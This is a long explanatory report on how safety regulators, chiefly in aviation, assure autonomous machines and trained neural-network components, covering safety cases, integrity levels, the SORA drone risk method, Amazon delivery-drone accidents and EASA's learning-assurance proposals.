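# How Safety Regulators in Aviation, Rail, Medicine, Shipping and Hazardous Work Have Adapted Their Rules for Autonomous Machines

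## What does a safety regulator need to see before a machine may act on its own?

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether dangerous equipment may be used, and on what conditions. They wrote most of their rules for machines that have a human operator and run software that engineers specify line by line. But drones, metro trains, ships and inspection robots can now work without a person deciding each step. Many machines also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These are usually neural networks, which are large sets of numerical weights that a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Regulators in aviation, rail, medicine, shipping and hazardous work have had to work out what evidence they need to judge such a machine safe enough.

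The duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for safety, must persuade the regulator that the machine is safe. The duty holder may be a manufacturer, an operator or an employer. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) explained that the regulator needs explicit evidence that the risks are tolerable, as well as a safe machine. Two of them worked at the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), and their paper is a good guide to how a regulator thinks.

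### Assurance, safety cases and integrity levels

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system has a required property, here mainly safety. A brake test on a new train is a small part of that work. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, divides the evidence into two kinds, one about the development process and the other about the finished product.

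Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what people need in real use. A train that stops within the specified distance passes verification, but it fails validation if that distance is too long for a wet line covered in leaves.

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case for a warehouse robot might include the claim that the robot cannot crush a worker because it slows down near people, supported by sensor tests and speed measurements. The same robot would need a new safety case to work in a school corridor because the setting is different.

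The evidence a regulator needs depends on how much harm a failure could do. Most sectors express this as an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous development and testing must be. The general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, has four levels, and the car industry's version, ISO 26262, also has four. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes five design assurance levels for aviation, which match five classes of hazard, from catastrophic to no safety effect. Software that could bring down an airliner needs the top level. The FAA thinks the second-lowest level, D, may be appropriate for a small drone even where a failure could cause loss of control, because fewer lives are at risk.

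A software integrity level indicates how rigorously the software should be developed, rather than a measured failure rate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in ISO 26262, including coding rules, reviews and kinds of test, which the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the level. This approach assumes that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Regulators rely on rigour partly because testing alone can support only modest claims of reliability.

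### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

A prescriptive rule states the method, while a goal-based rule states the outcome and lets the applicant choose the method. In an example from Penny and colleagues, a prescriptive regulator would require a one-metre rail along the edge of a cliff, while a goal-based regulator would require that people not fall over the edge.

They had several objections to a rule that requires a rail. A company that installs one has done everything the law asks, so if somebody still falls, whoever wrote the rule is to blame. They also argued that prescriptive rules are based on past experience, which may be useless or even dangerous for a new design, and that such rules can prevent companies from adopting better practice. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, reasoned similarly. According to its *Goal-based standards* page,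 its safety committee concluded in the 1990s that prescriptive rules could not cope with new ship designs.

Goal-based rules can also be harder to apply, because applicants may rely on many standards from different industries and the regulator must judge whether quite different arguments give equal confidence. There is also no firm evidence that goal-based rules lead to fewer accidents. *Goal-Based Safety Standards* (Rae and McDermid, 2012) examined whether there is an empirical basis for preferring either goal-based or prescriptive rules and reached no definitive conclusion. A UK government review of the two approaches found that pure versions of either are rare in practice. Ship construction is a typical mixture. The IMO requires adequate access to a ship's internal structures for inspection, and classification societies, which are private bodies that assess ships, write detailed rules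 on what counts as adequate. Independent auditors and the IMO then check those rules against the goal, according to Marine Link.

Goal-based rules are attractive for new technology such as neural networks, for which nobody has yet agreed on a requirement as specific as a one-metre rail. But somebody still has to say what evidence would show that a neural network meets the goal.

### How conventional safety software wins approval

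Suppose a company wants to run a driverless works vehicle on the tracks of a depot. The engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. One hazard is that the vehicle strikes a person, so they set a safety goal that the vehicle shall stop before it reaches anyone in its path. They then break the goal into smaller requirements until each is precise enough for one component. One requirement might be that the brake controller shall command full braking within 0.2 seconds of the detector reporting an obstacle closer than 40 metres.

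A programmer can turn that sentence into a few lines of code. A reviewer can trace those lines back to the hazard and check that nothing is missing. Testers can feed the controller distances of 41, 40 and 39 metres and time the response. Engineers call this arrangement the V model. Requirements run down one arm of the V in increasing detail, the code sits at the bottom, and tests run up the other arm, each checking the requirements at the same level.

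The CAA's draft rules for air traffic software, which Penny and colleagues described, asked for evidence of four things along this path:

- validity: the requirements state what safety in that setting needs;
- satisfaction: the software meets them;
- traceability: every safety requirement leads to a place in the design and the code, and the software's other functions do not interfere with safety;
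- configuration consistency: all the evidence concerns the version that will actually run.

The whole scheme depends on the assumption that each requirement is complete, so that engineers can check the next level down against it. "Closer than 40 metres" meets that condition.

### Where a trained obstacle detector breaks the chain

The same vehicle needs a component that detects from camera images whether a person is ahead. Engineers collect many thousands of images, annotators mark the people in them, and a computer adjusts the weights of a neural network until its output mostly matches the marks, so no programmer writes the rules for detecting a person.

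The requirement "detect a person" has no complete specification, because people crouch, carry ladders, wear hooded waterproofs and stand half hidden behind wagons. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can only partly define such human categories and that examples must supply the rest, which is why engineers turn to training. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) offers a more precise sample requirement: when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This makes the distance and position testable, but "pedestrian" is no better defined than before. Training images do not fill the gap, because they cover only the cases they show, while a specification covers every case of a kind, including those nobody has thought of. Dangerous situations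 are often rare, so the training set may not include them.

The FAA describes the conventional chain much as above and concludes that for learned components "those links are broken", because in place of ordinary code a network may hold thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no engineer can trace them to a higher requirement. Researchers have looked for something else to trace requirements to. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) raised the question of whether a requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians should be linked to particular parts of the network or to the training images of pedestrians. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) proposed several substitute links. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the limit of all such links. Engineers can connect a requirement to training data and test cases to show that single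 examples work, but they cannot show that the requirement holds in general.

Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 remains usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
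| Specification exists, but engineers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects people has both defects, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods can still be used on it.

The third difficulty concerns images unlike any in the training set. An engineer can read the brake controller's code to see what it will do at a distance nobody tested, but has no comparable way to predict how the detector will respond to a person in a costume or to a faulty lens. One remedy is for the system to reject unfamiliar input. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete safety case for the learned part of a car's emergency brake, includes such a requirement to stop the car from braking on false alarms. However, the system might also reject a real person in an unfamiliar posture. Dstl also warns that telling familiar input from unfamiliar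 can be hard, because there is no precise test of how closely a new image must resemble the training images.

An image detector with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same picture every time, but it can still be wrong about people in a way no document predicts. Some writers nevertheless attribute the problem to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for instance, stresses that a neural network may give different outputs for identical inputs, which is true of systems that choose their outputs by sampling, as many language models do. The same paper quotes a better explanation from an earlier aviation study, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic".

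Approval is still possible, but the applicant has to make a different argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) contends that the usual method, in which each integrity level has a list of measures, can hardly work for machine learning, and that developers should argue in each case why the measures they chose are sufficient. The system's architecture can also help. If the depot vehicle has a simple laser scanner that stops it for any solid object, the applicant has less to prove about the learned detector, and both AMLAS and Dstl allow for this.

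### Autonomy and learning are different things

A system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a human decision, and learned to the extent that its behaviour comes from data. Discussions of AI safety conflate the two, as do some official documents. Dstl, for example, defines autonomy as a characteristic of a system "using AI". *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines autonomy without reference to learning, as a system's ability to make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. The paper treats autonomy as a matter of degree, ranging from systems whose operator does everything to systems that never need an operator.

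A driverless metro can be fully autonomous without using machine learning. Conventional software sets the speed and stopping point by written rules, and fences and platform doors keep people off the track. The regulator can still trace each hazard to the code that addresses it, but has to ask who now does the driver's other jobs, such as noticing smoke or a coat caught in a door. A diagnostic tool that marks suspicious areas on a scan is the reverse case. It may rely entirely on machine learning, so the regulator can't trace hazards to code, but a doctor still decides on the treatment.

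York's guidance addresses the two problems in separate documents. AMLAS covers learned components. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers what autonomy adds to a machine's safety case, however its software is built: the setting in which the machine will act, the hazards its decisions can create, and what happens when it leaves that setting. The depot vehicle needs both documents because it drives itself and relies on a trained detector.

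### Operating limits and models that change

The regulator needs a written description of the setting in which the machine will act. An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions under which a system or function is designed to work. For the depot vehicle, these might be daylight, no snow, speeds up to 15 kilometres an hour and fenced track. Under the approach of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the ODD also guides the choice of training data for a learned component, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains. The component can still receive unfamiliar images within its ODD, because "daylight, no snow" covers an enormous number of scenes and the training set samples only some of them.

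Conditions also change while the machine is running, so Hawkins and colleagues require a separate argument that it remains safe outside its defined context. This argument usually relies on a fallback state, a safer condition that the machine enters when it can no longer stay within its limits. The obvious fallback is to stop, but Dstl notes that a stationary vehicle may be safe in a parking space and not on a level crossing.

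The component itself may also change after approval. A frozen model, which the FAA calls "learned" AI, changes only when its maker releases a new version. The maker may train that version on data collected in service, but every new version must go through safety assurance. A system under continual learning, which the FAA calls "learning" AI, keeps learning in use, so its behaviour can change without a new release. There is no fixed version to examine, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or repeated certification.

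### Products, operations and organisations

Regulators also differ in what they approve. Product approval covers a product's design. Under the FAA's rules, for example, an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before it can incorporate AI. Operational approval covers a particular activity, such as flying a certain drone over a certain stretch of countryside. Organisational approval covers how a company manages safety. In 2001, the CAA used this method for Britain's main air traffic control company, which approved its own safety cases under procedures that the CAA had accepted and audited. Smaller organisations sent their safety cases to the CAA.

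The choice between approving a product and approving an organisation matters for software that changes often. A retrained detector may count as a new product if the regulator approves products, but a regulator that approves organisations may let the company handle the change under its own procedures. Safety then depends heavily on how good those procedures are.

| Sector | Who regulates | What they approve |
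|---|---|---|
| Drones and other aircraft | FAA in the United States, EASA and national authorities in the EU, CAA in the UK | Aircraft designs and airlines; for many higher-risk drone flights, the operation |
| Railways | National safety authorities, with the EU Agency for Railways in the EU | Trains as products, and railway companies as organisations |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration in the United States; in the EU, notified bodies, which are assessors that governments designate | The product for a stated medical use; in the EU also the maker's quality system |
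| Ships | The IMO sets international rules; the states that register ships apply them, often through classification societies | Each ship as a product, and the shipping company's safety management |
| Hazardous workplaces | In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation | The nuclear regulator licenses the organisation that runs a site; elsewhere the employer carries the duty, and inspectors seldom approve a machine in advance |

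## How do aviation regulators decide whether a drone may fly without a pilot watching it?

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design wherever it flies. That suits airliners because they all carry people, so a crash is a disaster almost anywhere. A delivery drone carries nobody, so the danger depends mainly on who is underneath and what else is in the air. The same drone might fall harmlessly in a field or kill somebody in a shopping street. European regulators therefore approve the particular operation for most drone flights that need permission.

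Approval matters most when a drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), because no pilot on the ground can see a helicopter coming or a crowd gathering below. EU law puts the lowest-risk flights in an "open" category that needs no prior approval, and the riskiest in a "certified" category regulated much like manned aviation. For flights in the "specific" category between them, the operator must assess the risk and obtain an authorisation.

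Regulators usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to decide whether a drone may fly without a pilot watching it. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities whose members include the FAA, EASA and the CAA, sets out the current version, 2.5, in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added version 2.5 to EU guidance that September.

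SORA's two safety targets are less than one death on the ground per million flight hours and less than one collision with a manned aircraft per 10 million flight hours in mainly uncontrolled airspace. Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, the second target tightens to one collision per billion hours. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than manned aviation does. The method leaves out damage to infrastructure and collisions between two drones.

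### The ten steps of SORA

The operator starts with a concept of operations, which describes what the drone will do, where, with whom and under what limits. The operator also maps the space for normal flight and a margin around it where contingency procedures must bring a straying drone back. If those procedures fail, the drone should come down in the ground risk buffer, a strip of ground beyond the margin. JARUS considers control lost once no contingency procedure can handle the situation, or once the outcome "highly relies on providence".

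Steps 2 and 3 give the ground risk class. The operator finds the initial class in a table, using the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density anywhere in the mapped area. The operator can then lower the class by reducing the risk, for example by flying only when few people are about or fitting a parachute that softens the impact. One point off the class represents roughly a tenfold cut in risk.

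Steps 4 to 6 deal with the risk of colliding with manned aircraft. The air risk class runs from a, where encounters are extremely rare, to d, where they are frequent. It depends on altitude, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the ground below is urban. The operator can lower the class by restricting when or where the drone flies. If any risk remains, the operator needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, and the required performance rises with the class. Below 500 feet in class b, JARUS expects drones to avoid other aircraft mostly by descending rapidly.

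In step 7, the ground and air risk classes determine the operation's Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), SORA's version of an integrity level. Each class sets a minimum level, and the operation gets the higher of the two. For example, an operation with ground risk class 4 and air risk class c gets SAIL IV.

| SAIL | Final ground risk class that calls for it | Air risk class that calls for it |
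|---|---|---|
| I | 1–2 | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | none |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | none |
| VI | 7 | d |

Operations with a ground risk class above 7 fall outside SORA and belong in the certified category.

Step 8, containment, protects people beyond the buffer from a drone that flies away. Step 9 sets 17 operational safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and the reliability of the drone's systems. The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet each one. A measure's robustness is the lower of its integrity (how much it reduces risk) and its assurance (how certain that reduction is), so an excellent parachute with no test results is rated low. At low assurance the operator declares that it has met the objective, at medium it supplies supporting evidence, and at high a competent third party verifies the claim. In step 10, the operator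 compiles everything into what amounts to a safety case.

The levels are based on arithmetic, which EASA's draft guide *SAIL III Means of Compliance with OSO#05/10/12* (2023) sets out for level III. The guide assumes that one loss of control in 1,000 kills somebody. The target of one death per million flight hours therefore allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶). The guide also assumes that half of these losses have technical causes, so the drone's technical failures may cause no more than one loss of control every 2,000 hours.

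### The same drone over a suburb and over a city

For example, a delivery drone might be 3 metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second. Its parachute, which is of medium robustness, lowers its ground risk class by one. The drone is heavy enough to go through a roof, so the operator claims no reduction for people being indoors. In this example, the airspace is class b over a suburb of houses on large plots and class c over the city.

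| Entry | Thinly populated suburb | City |
|---|---|---|
| Highest population density per km² | Under 500 | Under 50,000 |
| Ground risk class before mitigation | 5 | 7 |
| Ground risk class with parachute | 4 | 6 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Requirement to detect and avoid aircraft | Low | Medium |
| SAIL | III | V |
| Objectives at high robustness | 1 | 14 |
| Objectives at medium robustness | 9 | 3 |
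| Objectives at low robustness | 6 | 0 |
| Objectives with no proof required | 1 | 0 |
| Containment | Low, if surrounding density averages under 5,000 per km² | Low |

The SAIL rises entirely because of the people on the ground. Over the city, the SAIL would be V even in airspace with air risk class b, although the drone could then use a less capable system for avoiding other aircraft.

The city flight requires much more evidence than the suburban one. Over the suburb, the only objective at high robustness concerns operating procedures, and the operator need not show that the drone's essential components follow an airworthiness design standard. Over the city, the operator must show this at medium robustness, and a third party must verify the drone's system safety, its radio link and its manufacturer's competence. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adds a check on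 the drone's design for EU operators. Up to SAIL III, national authorities mostly accept declarations about the design. At SAIL IV the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI a type certificate. Approving the operation therefore replaces certifying the aircraft only for low- and medium-risk flights. EASA has acknowledged industry complaints that the jump from SAIL IV to V is steep.

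The operator could avoid that jump with a better parachute. A parachute with high robustness would lower the city operation's risk class by two points instead of one, bringing it to class 5 and SAIL IV. The operator would then need a verification report instead of a type certificate, even though the drone's navigation and decision software would be no better.

The required level of containment depends on the surrounding area, out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes, here 6.3 kilometres. If the suburb borders a dense city, the suburban operator may need medium containment, even though the city operator needs only low. The city drone has already had to meet the standard for flying over crowded districts, so a flyaway adds less risk than one from the suburb would.

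### Britain's version

The CAA adopted its own version, UK SORA, on 3 March 2025 (UK CAA, *DECISION No. 46*, 2025), and it took effect that April. Under UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, an application that follows the method counts as meeting the JARUS safety targets. The CAA is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate assumptions behind those targets. A British approval therefore shows that the operator followed the method, but the claim that the method meets the target of one death per million hours rests partly on assumptions still under review.

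JARUS bases a drone's initial ground risk class on the fastest speed at which it can be commanded to fly, even if the operator plans to go slower. A later update from Britain's CAA lets applicants lower the class by using software or a mechanical device to limit the drone's speed, Unmanned Airspace reported. The operator may then need much less evidence, but the safety argument depends on the limiter working.

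### The American route and Part 108

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the FAA's Part 107 rules keep most commercial drones within sight of a pilot or observer, and that anyone who wants to fly farther needs an individual waiver. Amazon's delivery drones fly under Part 135, the rules for air cargo operators, with an exemption from the FAA. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace this case-by-case system with standing rules for flights beyond visual line of sight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that drones would take off from access-controlled sites and fly at or below 400 feet within FAA-approved boundaries.

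The Part 108 proposal has two levels of permission. A permit would cover smaller, lower-risk operations, with caps on the number and weight of the drones. A certificate would cover larger operations and more densely populated areas, and its holder would need a formal safety management system and face closer FAA oversight. The FAA would sort the ground into five categories by population density and reserve the denser ones for certificate holders. Population density would therefore help decide which permission a company needs, whereas SORA uses it in a calculation for each operation.

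Part 107 is aimed at individual pilots, while Part 108 would make the company responsible. The company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for its flights and flight coordinators to oversee the drones in the air. The manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, so the drone would not need a type certificate.

None of this was law on 3 December 2026, and the final text may differ from the proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule had been with the White House's regulatory review office since 10 July and that the statutory deadline was 7 December. The news site DroneXL (2026) reported that the FAA had already missed a 1 February deadline set by presidential order.

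DroneXL calls right of way the most contested provision. Under the proposal, a manned aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, for busier controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas. The rule would simplify the task of the drone's software, which could rely on radio signals from other aircraft instead of having to spot every one. But a pilot without the equipment would have to see a small drone in time to avoid it. The FAA reopened public comment on the issue in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

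### Amazon's crashes in 2024 and 2025

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has had several accidents, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated most of those described here. In December 2024, two MK30s fell four minutes apart at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Their software cut power to the propellers at 217 and 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carried a Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents. Faulty readings from the lidar, a laser device that measures distance, had led the software to register a landing. The MK30 also lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had.

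The NTSB's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists the probable cause as a recent software update that produced an improper altitude indication, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The evidence that the update contributed is therefore stronger than the evidence that rain did. The FAA approved Amazon's revised software on 12 March 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported, and Amazon said that it now used several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading could not cause an accident.

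Another MK30 crashed at Pendleton in February 2025 during a test of its contingency landing function. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how staff put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flew a second drone above the MK30 as it hovered. Both Pendleton accidents happened on test flights, where companies are supposed to find such faults, so they are weak evidence of how safe approved deliveries are.

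The accident in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025 happened during commercial operations. Workers had put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. An Amazon MK30 drone hit the crane at about 9:49. NTSB's *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) reports a second strike at about 9:58, while the crane operator was still assessing the first. A battery fire followed, but the NTSB recorded no injuries. Its factual reports do not assign a probable cause.

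Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona the next day and planned to resume them the day after (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). Amazon's review found no fault in the drones, according to the news aggregator Particle.news, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. That seems right even if every component worked as designed, because nothing in the operation stopped the second drone after the first crashed.

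Nobody died in these accidents, but this is only limited evidence that the MK30 is safe, because checking a target of one death per million flight hours takes many millions of hours of flying.

### Does approving the operation cover the software's decisions?

JARUS designed SORA for every level of automation. There is a good argument for paying limited attention to a drone's software, because a bad decision on board is unlikely to hurt anyone if the drone stays over empty fields and a separate device ends the flight at the boundary. EASA's draft guide for SAIL III follows this reasoning. It requires software whose errors could directly cause a loss of control to meet level D, the second-lowest design assurance level, but it requires no development assurance for that software if another part of the system, such as an independent safety monitor, can prevent the loss of control.

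Requirements tighten as the risk grows. At the high robustness level, the UK CAA's *OSO 5* requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe and that software whose errors could kill meet a standard acceptable to the CAA. Such a rule should catch faults like a power cut triggered by one faulty altitude reading.

The Tolleson accident is harder to fit into the method. SORA bases its ground risk class on the number of people and its air risk class on the number of manned aircraft, so a new crane affects neither. The operator has to deal with obstacles through its flight planning and procedures. Six of the 17 safety objectives concern the crew or human error, and none is specifically about whether the drone's own decisions are sound. The rules for avoiding aircraft include a "decide" function, but they cover only encounters with manned aircraft. EASA's guide also limits its safety assessment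 to technical failures. A drone that picks a poor landing spot while all its parts work as intended has not obviously had a technical failure.

SORA's guidance on software is therefore adequate only when the limits on the operation would keep people safe even if the drone made a bad decision. When a drone lands in a garden where a child may run out, safety depends on the drone's decision. A company might want to use a trained camera system to check that the garden is clear, but EASA's guide excludes AI technologies and requires a separate demonstration for them. To find out what evidence it needs, the drone maker would have to look to the proposals EASA is developing on trained software for aviation as a whole.

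## How would aviation regulators certify software that was trained instead of programmed?

EASA has no binding rules yet for trained software. It has published Concept Papers describing the evidence it expects to ask for, and in November 2025 it published a first proposal for regulations. Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, published in March 2024, covers only machine learning, and EASA warns in it that following the guidance does not guarantee approval. Applicants still have good reason to follow it, because EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects before formal rules are in force.

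*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's presentation for the agency, lists detecting obstacles on a drone delivery pad, finding runways and spotting other aircraft among the expected uses of trained software. Finding runways is the better example because EASA has worked on it the longest. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reports that the agency completed two joint projects with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, one on visual landing guidance and one on detecting traffic.

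### Levels of AI and depth of scrutiny

EASA classifies AI systems by how much a person hands over to them. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, gives most of the sublevels. The examples in the table are hypothetical uses of a camera system that recognises runways.

| Level | What the AI does | Runway example |
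|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts landing videos after the flight |
| 1A | Helps a person perceive or understand | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends continuing or abandoning the landing |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help a person reach their goal, under that person's oversight | Flies the approach that the pilot has chosen |
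| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Divides the work of landing with the pilot as conditions change |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Lands the aircraft while somebody on the ground stands by |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands the aircraft with no human involvement |

EASA also grades each system by the damage a failure could cause, using the design assurance levels already used for ordinary aviation software, because the system's level does not measure danger. A Level 1 display that shows the runway in the wrong place could cause a crash, while a Level 2 system that adjusts cabin lighting could do little harm.

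Issue 02 arranges the evidence in four building blocks. The applicant starts with trustworthiness analysis, describing what the system is for and who will use it, then assessing safety, information security and ethical questions such as whether pilots will lose skills. The second block, AI assurance, covers how the developer built and tested the system and whether engineers and accident investigators can get an explanation of its outputs. The third, human factors, covers the people who work with the system, including the explanations they get while using it. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, covers how the applicant deals with risk that remains because nobody can fully explain the trained component, for example by using a simpler system to monitor it.

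Every applicant has to complete the first block in full, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of the newest Concept Paper. How much work the other three require depends on the system's level and how much harm it could do.

### Learning assurance, applied to a runway detector

Learning assurance is EASA's substitute for tracing each requirement to lines of code. Aviation Today (2021) reported that when EASA first proposed it, the agency wanted to shift assurance towards the data and the training process. EASA thought the hardest part would be guaranteeing generalisation, meaning that a model trained on samples performs adequately on operational data it has never seen.

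The process adds a second V to the V model, forming a W. The first V covers the data and training, and the second covers putting the trained model into the aircraft.

Suppose a company is building landing guidance for small aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each camera image. Ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from those corners, and a display tells the pilot whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side. This is a Level 1 system because the pilot still flies the aircraft. The figures that follow are illustrative.

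The company begins with requirements. Its safety assessment distinguishes between a loss of guidance, which the pilot will notice, and wrong guidance without any warning, which is worse. The engineers might therefore require the network to place each corner within a few pixels and to give no answer when its confidence is low. They must also specify where these requirements apply. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* centres this work on three descriptions: the concept of operations, the operational domain of the whole system and the more detailed ODD of the trained part. The ODD might specify paved runways, daylight, distances from 3 kilometres down to 300 metres, and no snow. It also needs ranges for things a pilot would hardly think about, such as camera tilt and the height of the sun.

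The data requirements come from the ODD. A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they will in service. These two requirements can conflict. Low sun on a wet runway may be rare, so a representative data set will hold few examples of it, yet these may be exactly the conditions in which the detector fails. Coverage also requires a large number of images. If the engineers divide six conditions into five bands each, they get 15,625 combinations (5⁶), and ten images of each would total more than 150,000. Even then, ten images can't show everything that might be on or near a runway in a given combination of conditions.

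Annotators also have to mark the runway corners in each image. If they consistently mark the edge of the grass instead of the edge of the paving, the network will learn their mistake. Testing will not reveal the mistake if the same annotators marked the test images, so the company needs a separate check on the labels, perhaps against surveyed runway coordinates.

Before training starts, the engineers choose the type of network, the measure of error and the score that will count as a pass. Setting the pass mark early prevents them from adjusting it to fit the results. During training they have to balance two kinds of error, which Issue 02 calls bias and variance. A network that is too simple misses real patterns, and one that is too flexible may memorise the training runways. The company records the data, software and settings so that an auditor can trace each version to the training run that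 produced it.

Testers then verify the trained model. They run it on images not used in training and measure how often it misplaces a corner. They also test its robustness by adding blur, glare or a dirty lens, and look for behaviour nobody intended. For example, the network may have learned to find the runway from the taxiway beside it, because nearly every airport in the training set had one. Its average score would look excellent, but it might fail at a small airfield with no taxiway. To find this kind of fault, testers usually have to break the results down by type of airport.

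The trained model then has to run on the aircraft's computer, which is usually much less powerful than the machines used for training. Engineers may shrink the network by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. That rounding can move a predicted runway corner by a pixel or two, which matters more when the runway is 3 kilometres away than when it is close. The company therefore has to test the model again on the real hardware and check that each answer arrives in time. The code that carries out the network's arithmetic is ordinary software, so the existing rules for aviation software apply to it.

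Finally, the company must show that the training and test data stayed independent. This is easy to get wrong with video because a camera may record hundreds of nearly identical images in one landing. If the engineers shuffle all the images and divide them at random, the network will be tested on images almost identical to those it trained on. It is safer to put all the images from one landing, or better still from one airport, in the same set.

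If the detector completes 10,000 independent landings without a serious error, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 landings in 10,000 will go wrong. If the test set has 10,000 images from only 20 landings, and the images from each landing are practically the same, the company can claim with the same confidence only that fewer than about 14% of landings will go wrong. The test set also stops being independent of the model if engineers retrain the model each time it fails the test, because they gradually fit it to that test set. They then need a new one.

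Doing all this well does not show that the detector will be right in every case. According to mefby, EASA accepts this and aims to bound and manage the uncertainty. It uses the operational domain and the ODD as a substitute for traceability. The substitute is weaker, because an engineer may be able to show only that the image came from conditions the company had declared and tested.

### The first proposal for regulations

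EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It covers only data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2.

Before asking for authorisation, an applicant would have to complete a risk assessment covering both conventional failures and hazards specific to AI. EASA told Halldale that organisations would also need to define the system's operational domain, show that their data represent it, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent. Once the system is in use, organisations would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can follow.

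Much of the human-factors work on the runway display would be making sure that the pilot understands its limits and notices when it becomes unreliable. At Level 2 the system acts by itself, so the pilot must also be able to supervise it and take over. EASA's conference paper says that putting a human in the loop is not enough to ensure this, and tells authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

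The proposal excludes Level 3 and learning in service, and EASA says it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. One reason for the limit may be that, as the statistics above suggest, a company could hardly test a runway detector on enough independent landings to demonstrate the low failure rates that aviation requires where an error would be catastrophic.

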